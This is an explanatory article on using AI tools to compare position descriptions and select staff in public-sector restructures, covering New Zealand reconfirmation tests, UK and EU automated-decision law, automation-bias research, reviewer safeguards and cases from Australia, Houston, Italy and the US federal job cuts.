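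Deciding quickly can also be kind, because a long wait is hard on people whose jobs are in doubt. Fire and Emergency wanted its staff to know the outcome before Christmas.

The agency had allowed five weeks from opening consultation to deciding, but a year later it had decided nothing and the board gave up. Late consultation was only one cause, since some unions opposed any structural change and the board had reasons of its own. Still, the agency spent months after March discussing the reasons for change, which it could have done the previous winter.

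An agency can disclose information in stages. Before running any comparisons, it can tell unions which tool it plans to use and for what. This reveals nothing about anyone's job and lets the unions object to the method while it is still easy to change. The agency can hold individual comparisons until an assessor has checked them, then release them with the consultation document. Asking staff to correct their position descriptions needn't alarm anyone if the agency does it every year.

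If one in ten of the 700 employees challenged a comparison and each challenge took an hour to handle, the agency would spend 70 hours on them, about a quarter of the 274 hours it would save by not reading the documents for unflagged roles. But these challenges can't replace that reading, because few people who are keeping their jobs will look for a mistake.

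## Making the reconfirmation decision

After consultation, a manager has to decide whether each employee's new position is close enough to the old one for reconfirmation. Even with an accurate list of differences between the two position descriptions, somebody has to judge how much each difference matters, and some of the work may not appear in either description.

### How similar is similar enough?

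In New Zealand, an agency considering reconfirmation asks whether the new job is almost the same as the old one, while a court considering redundancy asks whether the old job still exists. A job can therefore change too much for reconfirmation but not enough for redundancy.

The *A-Z Guide Restructuring and Redundancy* (Employers' & Manufacturers' Association, 2024) explains that a position is redundant if a reasonable person would see a sufficient difference between it and the new one. According to the law firm Lane Neave, some older cases suggest that a 20% change is enough. The firm prefers a broader assessment that includes whether the new position breaks the continuity of employment.

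Losing the weekend on-call roster, a day's work each week, changes the equipment coordinator's job by 20%. That is four times the 5% that MBIE allows for reconfirmation, but within the 25% it allows for reassignment. It is at the threshold in the older cases.

The Employment Court of New Zealand was not persuaded by a much larger change in *Johnston v The Fletcher Construction Company Limited* (2019). Grant Johnston, an accountant, had worked for the company for about 29 years. It decided to replace four senior accounting positions, including his, with seven new ones, and he applied for one of them and got it. But the new contract left out redundancy compensation, and he had built up an entitlement to about 44 weeks' pay. The company then offered him either the new job with compensation capped at 26 weeks or his old job on its existing terms. He refused both, later resigned, and argued that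 the company should have made him redundant.

Johnston estimated that about 55% of his duties had moved elsewhere. Insurance had taken up to 25% of his time, construction bonds, guarantees and tender information another 15%, and tasks such as dealing with auditors a further 15%. The court still found the old and new positions "sufficiently similar" that nobody could reasonably conclude the old one had ceased to exist. The court pointed to the same location, manager and status, the same skills and experience, and similar tasks, according to Ius Laboris' *When an employee wants to be made redundant* (2020).

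The case doesn't establish that employers can change 55% of a job. The 55% figure was Johnston's own estimate, and he stood to gain 44 weeks' pay from it. The company had also kept his old job open. But the ruling does show that a percentage settles little. Agencies can reasonably use one to identify jobs that need a proper discussion, as long as they then hold it.

Fire and Emergency New Zealand has described its test in two ways. Under the staff glossary, employment terms must be the same. In its letter to Quicken, the organisation wrote that assessments consider the "overall alignment" of responsibilities, skills and requirements, which sounds looser and leaves out pay and other terms. The coordinator, who keeps nine duties out of ten but moves up two grades, might pass the test described in the letter but would fail the one in the glossary. A manager needs to know which version applies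 before assessing anyone's job.

The employee's contract may contain another test. Business Canterbury's *Restructure Done Well* describes a portfolio manager at the New Zealand Transport Agency whose agreement ruled out redundancy compensation if the agency offered redeployment on "substantially the same" terms. A tool given only two position descriptions can't identify which wording governs the case.

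If the new job does match, the employer should offer it. The Northern Advocate reported on a farm employer that disestablished a worker's position and told him he could apply for a new job as a junior shepherd. The court held that the employer should have offered him that job, because he clearly had the skills and experience.

A person's suitability for a job is separate from the similarity between two jobs. In *New Zealand Steel Ltd v Haddad* (2023), the issues before the Employment Court of New Zealand included how similar three new IT management roles were to the old one, whether Haddad had the skills for them, and whether the company could establish that without an interview. Comparing position descriptions only helps to assess how similar the roles are.

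### The work people actually do

Nobody ever filled in the schedule of duties in Johnston's employment agreement. The only written list was one he made himself for a performance review. An AI tool comparing his old job with the new one would have had almost no written information about the old job, but would probably still have produced a table that showed no uncertainty.

NZEI Te Riu Roa's *Collective Agreement for Field Staff*, the education union's agreement with the Ministry of Education for staff such as psychologists and speech therapists, has a better starting point. The unsigned 2026–2027 text requires the new job description to be the same, or very nearly the same, as "what the employee currently does". The salary and location must also be the same, and the other terms, including career prospects, must be no less favourable.

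The ministry must tell all affected employees about proposed reconfirmations, so they can judge whether they also meet the criteria. It also gives the employees it plans to reconfirm copies of their current and proposed job descriptions. The union can propose an employee the ministry has overlooked, if that employee believes their job is similar enough to a new one. This would have partly answered the question staff at Fire and Emergency raised about people whose real work the agency didn't know.

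An assessor can find out what work an employee actually does by talking to the employee and the manager separately, with the comparison in front of them. It helps to ask what takes up most of the week, what work the description leaves out, and which listed duties the employee no longer performs.

The employee and the manager may both have reasons to slant their answers. An employee with a large redundancy entitlement may stress the differences between the old and new roles, as Johnston did, while one who badly wants to stay may play them down. A manager who helped design the new structure may see matches too readily. If their accounts conflict, the assessor can check records that neither of them wrote for the restructure. Finance records show whether the coordinator has been approving purchases above $50,000 since 2023, and rosters show who has been covering the weekends.

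### Authority and knowledge in different hands

At the Ministry of Education, the Secretary for Education decides but needs the union's agreement, which the union can't unreasonably withhold. Large agencies usually delegate the decision to a manager, so the file should name the manager and the delegation.

At Fire and Emergency, managers decide from the position impact assessments, so the only person who has read the underlying documents may be an assessor with no authority to decide.

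An agency can ensure that whoever makes the decision has both the authority and the evidence, either by giving the assessor authority to decide or by giving the manager the evidence. The second is easier in most hierarchies. The manager should receive the two position descriptions, the employee's comments and the AI output along with the assessment, and should have enough time to read them. At half an hour each, a manager with 30 decisions needs two full working days and cannot properly review them all between two meetings.

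### The British test for meaningful involvement

New Zealand's Privacy Act has no special rule on automated decisions, but the United Kingdom recently rewrote its own rule, which covers in some detail what a human reviewer must do.

The UK used to ban most fully automated decisions with serious effects. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now permits them with safeguards, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new provisions, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's data protection regulation, took effect on 5 February 2026 and aren't retroactive. They apply to significant decisions about a person that have "no meaningful human involvement".

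The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, set out what that phrase means in draft guidance. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- review the decision while it is still possible to change it;
- have the authority and discretion to change it;
- understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

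The reviewer should do this for every decision about a person, because spot checks leave some decisions with no human involvement. The organisation should also record how the human took part. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as taking part.

One of the regulator's examples is close to a restructure. A clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the attendance data before deciding to issue a warning. The regulator counts this review as meaningful. The manager looked at the underlying data, and the equivalent data in a restructure are the position descriptions and the evidence about the work.

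If reviewers at the hypothetical agency with 700 roles read only the roles that its tool flagged, nobody reads the other 548. If the agency then reconfirms those 548 people because the tool reported no change, under the guidance those decisions would have no human involvement, even though a manager's name appears on every letter. Being kept on isn't a significant decision for most of the 548, but it is for the eight whose jobs have materially changed. The regulator advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone if they can't tell which people a decision seriously affects.

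The British provisions apply only to personal information. A list of differences between two unnamed documents is probably outside them, much like AI meeting summaries, which the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) treats as generally out of scope. That argument is much weaker once the agency files the result under Ana's name and uses it to decide where she goes. The ICO also warns that organisations that misidentify the decision can easily misjudge whether a human was involved at the right point. An agency could make that mistake by looking only at the manager's final approval if the real choice came earlier, when someone accepted the tool's list.

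The ICO's guidance isn't settled yet. Its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, still described the regulator's products on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Credit scores and Uber drivers

Unlike Britain, the European Union has kept its ban on decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based "solely" on automated processing. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation allows them only if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that European regulators wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review".

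In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the argument that a tool only advises. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculated how likely people were to repay their debts, and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau could have claimed that it decided nothing, while the bank could have claimed that a human had made the decision.

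Under that reasoning, Fire and Emergency's statement that its tool "does not make decisions" would not be enough. A court would want to know how often managers departed from the tool's output. But SCHUFA scored people rather than jobs, so a list of differences with no employee's name attached, which an assessor checks against both documents, looks safe. A label such as "92% similar", attached to a named employee and almost never overruled, is much closer to a credit score.

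In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human review of Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber said that members of a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases and had to agree, but it had not adequately shown what they knew or were qualified to judge. An agency that relies on two signatures as evidence of human review could have the same difficulty.

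Complaints from 171 French drivers led the Dutch data protection authority to fine Uber in a similar case, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that Uber's system automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings between 2018 and 2022, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters its policies include human reviews.

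| Use of the tool | UK provisions | EU Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| It lists differences, and an assessor reads both documents before an informed manager decides | Outside | Outside |
| It scores a named employee's job, and managers almost always follow the score | Probably covered, so the agency needs safeguards | Probably covered after SCHUFA, so the agency needs an exception |
| It clears jobs that nobody then reads | Probably covered where the result significantly affects someone | Probably covered on the same condition |

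These classifications are judgements, because no court appears to have ruled on a comparison of position descriptions. Article 22 binds Dutch ministries, so the planned Dutch job cuts could lead to such a case. None of these rules binds a New Zealand agency, but it can apply the same standard of proof by showing who reviewed the comparison, what they read, and what they changed.

### Experiments on people who check AI advice

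In decades of tests, researchers have found that people often miss a machine's mistakes, yet the law assumes that an informed person with authority will catch them.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid and some using only the instruments. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, while students without it responded correctly to the same events 97% of the time. A duty missing from an AI tool's list is the same sort of failure, because nothing prompts the reviewer to look for it.

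*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands about whether to renew a teacher's contract, with 605 participants in the first, 904 in the second and 1,345 civil servants in the third. Participants received a prediction of the teachers' performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, and followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. This is reassuring only if people check human experts carefully, because an assessor who would accept a colleague's comparison without checking it has the same problem with or without AI.

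More recent experiments test deliberately bad AI advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between job candidates of different races for 16 occupations, across 1,526 scenarios. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so that they could control the bias. With no AI, or with neutral advice, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, a result that *BiasLab* (2026) cites as a warning for HR departments. Some were still swayed even when they thought the recommendations were poor.

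Those participants were members of the public, but professionals didn't do much better. *Does Human Oversight Prevent Discriminatory Outcomes?*, a 2025 study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as a fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination.

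Both hiring studies probably overstate the danger for position comparisons. When candidates are about equally qualified, nothing in their CVs shows that the recommendation is wrong. Each decision to accept it is defensible, and the bias appears only across many decisions. In a position comparison, by contrast, a reviewer who checks the documents can see that a spending limit has changed.

A medical trial comes closer, because its cases had right answers. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. All the doctors had completed AI training, which evidently didn't fully protect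 them from being misled. But the sample was small, and diagnosing a patient is harder than comparing two short documents.

There is also evidence that reviewers can make a good tool's results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task and worsen them when people were worse. As language models improve, reviewers' corrections may therefore introduce more errors than they remove. This is a reason to measure the reviewers' performance as well as the tool's, but not a good reason to remove reviewers from restructuring decisions, because they know things about the job that the tool was never given.

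### What the reviewers leave behind

Suppose the hypothetical agency's reviewers read only the 152 flagged roles and correct 80% of the 60 false flags:

60 × 0.8 = 48 people correctly cleared, and 60 − 48 = 12 still wrongly treated as affected.

The reviewers reduce the number of wrong results from 68 to 20, but they correct none of the eight wrong reconfirmations because they never see the eight missed changes.

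The calculation so far assumes that reviewers never dismiss a correct flag, but a reviewer who has just dismissed a string of false flags may well do so. If reviewers dismiss 5% of the 92 correct flags, about five more people are added to the eight, and the total rises to about 25.

Reading the 548 unflagged roles takes another 274 hours. If the readers catch 80% of the missed changes there, they find about six, at roughly 43 hours each. Correcting a false flag takes about an hour and a half, so a manager with a deadline will be tempted to stop after the flagged roles. But at $60 an hour for the adviser's time, finding each missed change costs about $2,600, much less than Ana's redundancy compensation of $37,400 in the earlier example.

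The bigger objection to reading everything is that readers also make mistakes. If they wrongly see a material change in 2% of the 540 unchanged roles, they create about 11 new errors while fixing six. A second person should therefore check every change found among the unflagged roles before anyone acts on it. This check would cover about 17 roles and take less than nine hours.

Readers may also miss more of the eight than this assumes, because people are bad at finding rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. About 1.5% of the unflagged roles have material changes. Reading two documents isn't the same as scanning an image, but boredom presumably has a similar effect.

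### Comparing the safeguards

An agency can strengthen the review in several ways. The times below are estimates for 700 roles and exclude the 76 hours for reading the flagged ones.

| Safeguard | Extra time | Can it find false flags? | Can it find missed changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor judges every role before seeing the output | 274 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Second person reads the flagged roles | 76 hours | Yes | No |
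| Random check of 170 unflagged roles | 85 hours | No | Some |
| Written reasons, at five minutes a role | 58 hours | Yes | Only if the writer has read the documents |
| Tracking disagreement with the tool | A few hours | Indirectly | Indirectly |

The case is strongest for having the assessor judge before seeing the AI output. The assessor reads both documents, writes down the differences and a provisional finding, and then opens the AI output. If a difference appears on only one list, the assessor checks the documents again. If the assessor misses 10% of material changes and the tool misses 8%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.8% of the changes. In practice their mistakes will overlap more than this, because a badly written description confuses both.

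The experimental evidence for this order is encouraging but mixed. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested 199 people with designs that made them think before accepting AI advice, including one that asked for their own answer first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with just showing an explanation, although people liked them less. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied only 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who recorded a view first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Clinging to a first view is less of a danger with position descriptions, since the assessor can settle most disagreements by checking the relevant line.

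A second reader helps only if they work independently. If they also correct 80% of the false flags they see, the 12 that remain fall to two or three. But someone who sees both the tool's output and a colleague's signature has two reasons to agree. Skitka and colleagues' later flight simulation study, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation hadn't announced. An agency should give the second reader the documents without the first reader's finding, and have a third person resolve disagreements.

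Random checks of unflagged roles are better for measuring the problem than for fixing it. Checking 170 of the 548 gives about a 95% chance of including at least one of the eight missed changes, but on average it includes only two or three of them and leaves the rest undetected. If a check finds even one, the agency should therefore read all the unflagged roles. It should commit to this before the check starts, when nobody knows how inconvenient the result will be.

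Written reasons work through accountability. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that people made fewer automation bias errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. But *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reported that, in an experiment with 2,784 people reviewing AI suggestions, participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they marked. If an agency asks for reasons only when an assessor overrules the tool, its assessors are likely to accept more wrong suggestions too, because agreeing is less work.

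The assessor should write reasons either way, including something the tool couldn't have known. Any chatbot could write "The responsibilities are substantially aligned." A useful entry for the coordinator would read: "Finance records show no purchase above $50,000 since 2023. The manager confirms that the new limit is a real increase. Grade rises by two. Not suitable for reconfirmation."

Tracking how often assessors disagree with the AI is the easiest safeguard, and it can quickly expose an inattentive reviewer. A careful assessor in the hypothetical agency should overturn roughly four flags in ten. If flags are assigned at random, the chance that ten in a row are all correct is about 0.7%. An assessor who accepts their first ten without a change therefore probably isn't reading them, which is at least a reason to ask.

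A disagreement rate can't show whether the corrections were right, and assessors who know that managers are watching it can overturn a few flags for appearance's sake. The agency can address both problems by planting test cases in each assessor's queue. It already has pairs with known changes from testing the tool, and it can include some where the tool's list leaves out a real change. An assessor who misses the planted $500,000 spending limit will probably miss a real one too, so the agency can recheck that person's work before any letters go out.

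## Selecting between people when there are too few positions

When five people do the same job and the new structure has only three positions, the agency has to move from comparing jobs to comparing people, which means using their personal records.

Selection also ranks employees against each other, so a mistake about one person usually affects others too. If a panel scores one employee too generously, somebody else may lose their job. A comparison of positions can safely err towards flagging differences, but no such bias is safe in a ranking, because moving one person up moves another down.

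Selection decisions don't always have a right answer to check against. A reviewer can check whether two position descriptions give different spending limits, but somebody has to decide whether long experience should outweigh stronger technical skills, based on what the agency needs.

### Five people and three positions

Suppose five equipment coordinators compete for three positions. A panel scores each of them out of ten on skills (weighted 50%), experience (30%) and past performance (20%). Hemi, one of the coordinators, scores 9, 8 and 8, for a total of (0.5 × 9) + (0.3 × 8) + (0.2 × 8) = 8.5.

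| | Skills | Experience | Performance | Total at 50/30/20 | Total at 45/35/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemi | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8.50 | 8.45 |
| Priya | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7.80 | 7.90 |
| Carla | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6.90 | 6.75 |
| Dev | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6.80 | 6.90 |
| Ruth | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.50 | 5.55 |

With the first set of weights, Dev and Ruth lose their positions. If five percentage points are moved from skills to experience, Carla loses her position instead of Dev, although nobody's scores have changed.

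The tipping point is closer than that. If *e* is the weight on experience and performance stays at 20%, Carla's lead over Dev is

2 × (0.8 − *e*) − 3*e* = 1.6 − 5*e*,

which reaches zero when *e* is 32%. No manager can show that experience is worth 30% of this job rather than 33%. The scores are no firmer, since one more point for Dev on skills would add 0.5 to his total and put him well ahead.

Hemi and Priya appear to have earned their places, but the panel can't yet choose between Carla and Dev. The agency should have a rule for this, written before anyone was scored, such as treating any gap below 0.3 as a tie and giving both people the same practical exercise. It can recalculate the totals with other weights to see how much the result depends on them, but it must not then choose the weights that produce the result it prefers.

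A language model told to "rank these five for three positions" has to weigh skills against experience, but nobody has specified how much weight each should get. The weights could shift by two or three points between runs, or when someone rewords the prompt, and the output would still be a tidy list from one to five. If the model gives its weights afterwards, they may not be the ones that produced the list.

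### A procedure people can check

Australia's federal public service defines fair selection in more detail than most. The *Annual Report 2021–22* (2022) of the Merit Protection Commissioner, who reviews the service's employment decisions, sets out the legal test. The process must be competitive and must compare people's work-related qualities with those the duties genuinely require. The agency must decide the purpose of the process in advance, tell candidates how it works, apply it fairly and document it. These rules cover hiring and promotion, but they matter more in a restructure, where someone wrongly passed over can lose their job.

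For the five coordinators, a sound procedure would run like this:

1. The agency consults on the criteria, weights and tie rule, and fixes them before anyone opens a personnel file.
2. It names the evidence for each criterion. For skills, that might be a purchasing exercise and two examples of past work.
3. It describes what the scores mean. A seven for skills could require having run a tender alone, and a five having helped with one.
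4. Two or three panel members score everyone separately, without seeing one another's marks.
5. The panel meets to moderate the scores, which means discussing each large disagreement with the evidence on the table. It keeps the original marks alongside the agreed ones.
6. A spreadsheet adds up the totals.
7. The decision-maker reads the evidence on both sides of the cut-off and writes reasons for each person.

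Software can play a small part by scheduling interviews, transcribing them if the candidates agree, and checking that every score has evidence beside it. A spreadsheet should do the arithmetic, because it gives the same answer every time and shows its formula.

Official advice differs on what AI may do in recruitment. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Principles for agency use of AI in Recruitment* (2026) let federal agencies use AI to assess candidates, under human oversight, but not to make the final decision. Agencies must tell candidates which tools they will use and when, and must be able to explain and defend every decision. New South Wales is stricter. According to iTnews' *NSW gov employers 'should not' use AI for hiring decisions*, its guidelines advise against using AI to screen candidates or decide between them, but allow it to summarise their answers and the interviewers'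 notes.

That exception covers more than it appears to. If a summary leaves out the one tender Dev ran alone, a panel that reads only summaries will give him a five instead of a seven. The federal principles have a different weakness. They suggest that a panel check AI shortlisting by moderation or by reviewing a random sample of applications, which is reasonable with thousands of applicants. With five colleagues, the panel can read everything, so it has no excuse for sampling.

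### Services Australia's overturned promotions

In December 2020, Services Australia, which runs the country's welfare payments, advertised jobs at two grades and received about 18,000 applications. It outsourced the selection and tried a new, fully online process with AI-assisted and automated techniques, in which no panel sifted the applications or interviewed anyone. Applicants took psychometric tests, filled in questionnaires and recorded video answers. They had to reach a benchmark at each step to go on to the next, and their rating at the last step determined whether they entered a pool of people suitable for promotion.

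The agency promoted 747 public servants from the pools. Colleagues who had missed out could ask for a review, and independent three-member committees looked at 115 of the promotions. They overturned 11, each time because another applicant in the review had more merit.

That is 9.6%, compared with 0.65% across the rest of the public service in the same year, where committees reviewed 154 promotions and overturned one. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and the Commissioner concluded that the process had not always selected the best candidates.

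It is impossible to tell from the Merit Protection Commissioner's account how much of this the AI caused, because Services Australia changed several things at once. It dropped the panel, used pass-or-fail hurdles and applied one set of criteria to two grades. Any of these changes could have let weaker candidates through even without AI.

The 11 may also understate the problem. The Australian Public Service Commission says reviewers at that time could only assess whether the applicant who complained was better than the person promoted. They didn't consider other candidates or whether the process was flawed, so the figures don't count strong applicants who failed the first online test and never sought a review. Later amendments strengthened the reviews. In 2024–25 committees overturned 11 of 355 promotions, or 3%, according to the Commission's *Merit in the APS*.

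Services Australia reviewed its methods and changed them for later bulk rounds. The Merit Protection Commissioner's office drew on the episode in its *Guidance material for using AI-assisted recruitment tools*, which advises agencies to avoid rejecting anyone on the result of a single AI-assisted test, and to run a new tool alongside the old method first. Of 66 agencies surveyed in 2022, 15 had used AI-assisted or automated tools in the previous year. Most of those that had given them up said the tools didn't work as intended.

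Running the tool alongside a panel assessment is odd in a small restructure. An agency choosing three coordinators from five people doesn't have the problem of scale that Services Australia had, and once a panel has properly assessed all five, the tool saves no work.

### Houston's secret scores

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district in Texas rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The model compared the growth in test scores of each teacher's students with the state average. SAS divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and used the resulting ratio to sort teachers into five bands. Teachers with a ratio below −2 were in the lowest band.

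The bands had consequences. The district added low scores to its official grounds for not renewing a contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Nine teachers and their union sued. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes what they were up against:

- SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and showed them to neither the teachers nor the district.
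- The district did not check the scores or pay anyone else to.
- The teachers' expert, who had far more access than any teacher, couldn't reproduce them.
- The district wouldn't promptly correct a known mistake, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of everyone, and that could change other teachers' results.

The judge called this last feature "house-of-cards fragility". To verify her own score, a teacher would have needed the data behind everyone else's.

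The district argued that the score was only one factor and that a hearing officer was free to ignore it. The judge wrote that, given the district's targets, it "beggars belief" that any officer would ignore it. An agency that calls its tool advisory while its managers are working to a headcount target should expect similar skepticism.

The teachers also argued that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to be rational, were too vague, and breached equal protection. These three claims failed, the first because the US Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Their claim to fair procedure survived because they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, which probably made the measure unlawful.

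That claim never reached trial. Under the settlement, which Education Week (2017) reported in October, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores while the teachers couldn't independently test or challenge those scores. It also agreed to set up a panel with faculty members to discuss appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, an announcement by the national union AFT.

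### Italy's unexplained postings

In 2015, Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts under a large hiring plan. Some experienced secondary teachers were given posts hundreds of kilometres from home, in a type of school where they had never worked. Weeks later, in the plan's next phase, teachers ranked below them got permanent jobs in their home province and chosen subject.

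The Council of State (Consiglio di Stato), Italy's highest administrative court, sided with the teachers in *Cons. Stato Sez. VI, Sent., (ud. 06/12/2018) 08-04-2019, n. 2270* (2019). It thought software well suited to sorting large numbers of applications by objective rules, and said automation could guard against careless or dishonest officials. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative act like any other, so citizens and judges must be able to learn, in language they can follow, who wrote it, how it reaches its results, what priorities it applies and what data it uses. The ministry couldn't explain the postings, and the court held that this alone was enough to invalidate the procedure.

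The postings also appeared to contradict the statute, which required the ministry to go through each teacher's preferences in order. By the time of the judgment, the ministry had already moved the teachers to suitable posts under an interim order.

A second case concerned transfers in 2016. The ministry argued that its algorithm merely put its rules into mathematical form. In Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), the court replied that a public body has to prove that its software follows the law. The judgment drew three principles from European law. People must be able to know that an algorithm is involved and understand its logic. A human must be able to check, confirm or reject its result. The algorithm must not discriminate. The court also rejected a supplier's wish for confidentiality as a defence, because a company that sells software for official decisions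 accepts the transparency those decisions require.

The two judgments differ on whether software can exercise discretion, which matters for redundancy. The April ruling held that it can't, and that discretion belongs at the stage when people design the rules. The December ruling found no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions. Under the stricter April ruling, an agency could let a program apply published weights to a panel's scores, but couldn't let it assign the scores. That seems the better rule for choosing who leaves.

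Neither judgment stops a ministry from posting teachers using criteria other than merit. The Court of Cassation, Italy's top civil court, has accepted such criteria and held the transfer procedure lawful, according to Unidprofessional's *Procedura mobilità docenti*.

### Software in the American cuts

Much of what people believe about AI's role in the 2025 US federal job cuts comes from anonymous sources.

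AutoRIF, short for Automated Reduction in Force, is a decades-old Department of Defense program that helps officials draw up retention registers, the ranked lists that determine who is laid off first. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central HR agency, advertises help with AutoRIF in *Reductions in Force*. Sorting people by tenure, veterans' preference, service and performance does not require AI.

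Information about the overhaul of AutoRIF comes from press reports. In February 2025, Wired reported that engineers from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, were working on the program. *DOGE-led software revamp to speed US job cuts*, a Reuters story from that May reprinted by DZRH, cites four anonymous sources who said developers under DOGE's direction had built a faster web version. Three of the sources said it had been renamed the Workforce Reshaping Tool.

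It is unclear whether any of this involved AI. The New Republic's *What Essential Jobs Will DOGE’s AI Mass-Firing Tool Accidentally Cut?* called it an AI tool. Kunkler (2025) was more careful, writing in *Seems a bit DOGE-y*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, that outsiders did not know how the engineers had changed it. A former HR official quoted in Raw Story's *DOGE updating government software to automate firing of federal workers* pointed out that official guidance requires people to confirm all the data by hand and lets employees examine the registers.

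A claim about language models also rests only on news reporting. In February 2025 NBC News, citing unnamed sources, wrote that an AI system would read federal workers' emails listing what they had done that week and help decide whether their jobs were necessary. The best-documented use of a language model in the wider cost-cutting was on contracts rather than staff. ProPublica obtained the code and found, in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025), that the model read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract and badly misstated what some were worth.

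The clearest dispute over data has no proven link to AI. On 1 April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services told about 10,000 employees they were losing their jobs, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Jackson v. Kennedy*. Seven of them sued. They allege that the department used the wrong performance ratings and the wrong competitive areas, the units within which employees compete to stay, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jackson v. Kennedy*. Their complaint quotes the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., as saying "Personnel that should not have been cut, were cut", according to HRD's *Court lets 10,000 HHS workers sue over terminations using bad data*.

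A wrong rating does measurable damage, because the federal rules in force at the time turned ratings into extra years of service. A top rating was worth 20 years, the next 16 and a satisfactory one 12. The agency averaged the last three and rounded up. An employee with three top ratings got 20 extra years. If the file wrongly showed one of them as satisfactory, the average became

(20 + 20 + 12) ÷ 3 = 17.3, rounded up to 18,

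and the employee dropped behind otherwise equal colleagues with a year less service. No amount of care at the ranking stage would have revealed the error. The formula may yet change, since OPM proposed new rules in March 2026, to which Menchaca's *Public Comment Reduction in Force* responds on behalf of the Niskanen Center, a think tank.

In January 2026 Judge Beryl Howell let the claim over inaccurate records go ahead under federal privacy law. She rejected the argument that the workers first had to go to the civil service appeals board, and dismissed the claims against individual officials as duplicates, according to Bloomberg Government's *HHS Workers Advance Agency-Wide Layoff Proposed Class Action* (2026). The ruling didn't establish that the records were wrong. The workers were also still seeking approval to sue as a class after the ruling, according to Government Executive's *Laid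 off HHS employees win judge approval to seek class action suit* (2026).

### What a language model would repeat

None of these cases is known to have depended on a language model choosing who stayed. The same failures could also occur when a model makes that choice, and two of them would get worse.

| Case | What failed | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Merit: the process sometimes passed over better candidates | Likely to recur, because a model can reward a well-written application over ability to do the work |
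| Houston | Checkability: nobody outside SAS could verify a score | Worse, because even the supplier can't trace a score step by step |
| Italy | Explanation: the ministry couldn't say why teachers got their posts | Worse, because the model has no fixed rule to publish |
| US health department | Data quality: wrong records, according to the workers | The same, because the model takes the file as given |

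Italy's ministry could in principle have published its rules, since a conventional program follows rules. The British trade department chose fixed rules over AI partly for this reason. An agency using a language model can usefully release the prompt and the output, but these don't show why Carla came third.

Scores can also become linked, as they were in Houston, if an adviser pastes five employees' files into one prompt. Each person's result can then depend on the other four files and the order of all five, so correcting a mistake in Ruth's file and running the prompt again might change Carla's result. Assessing each person in a separate prompt avoids this but doesn't make any single score easier to verify.

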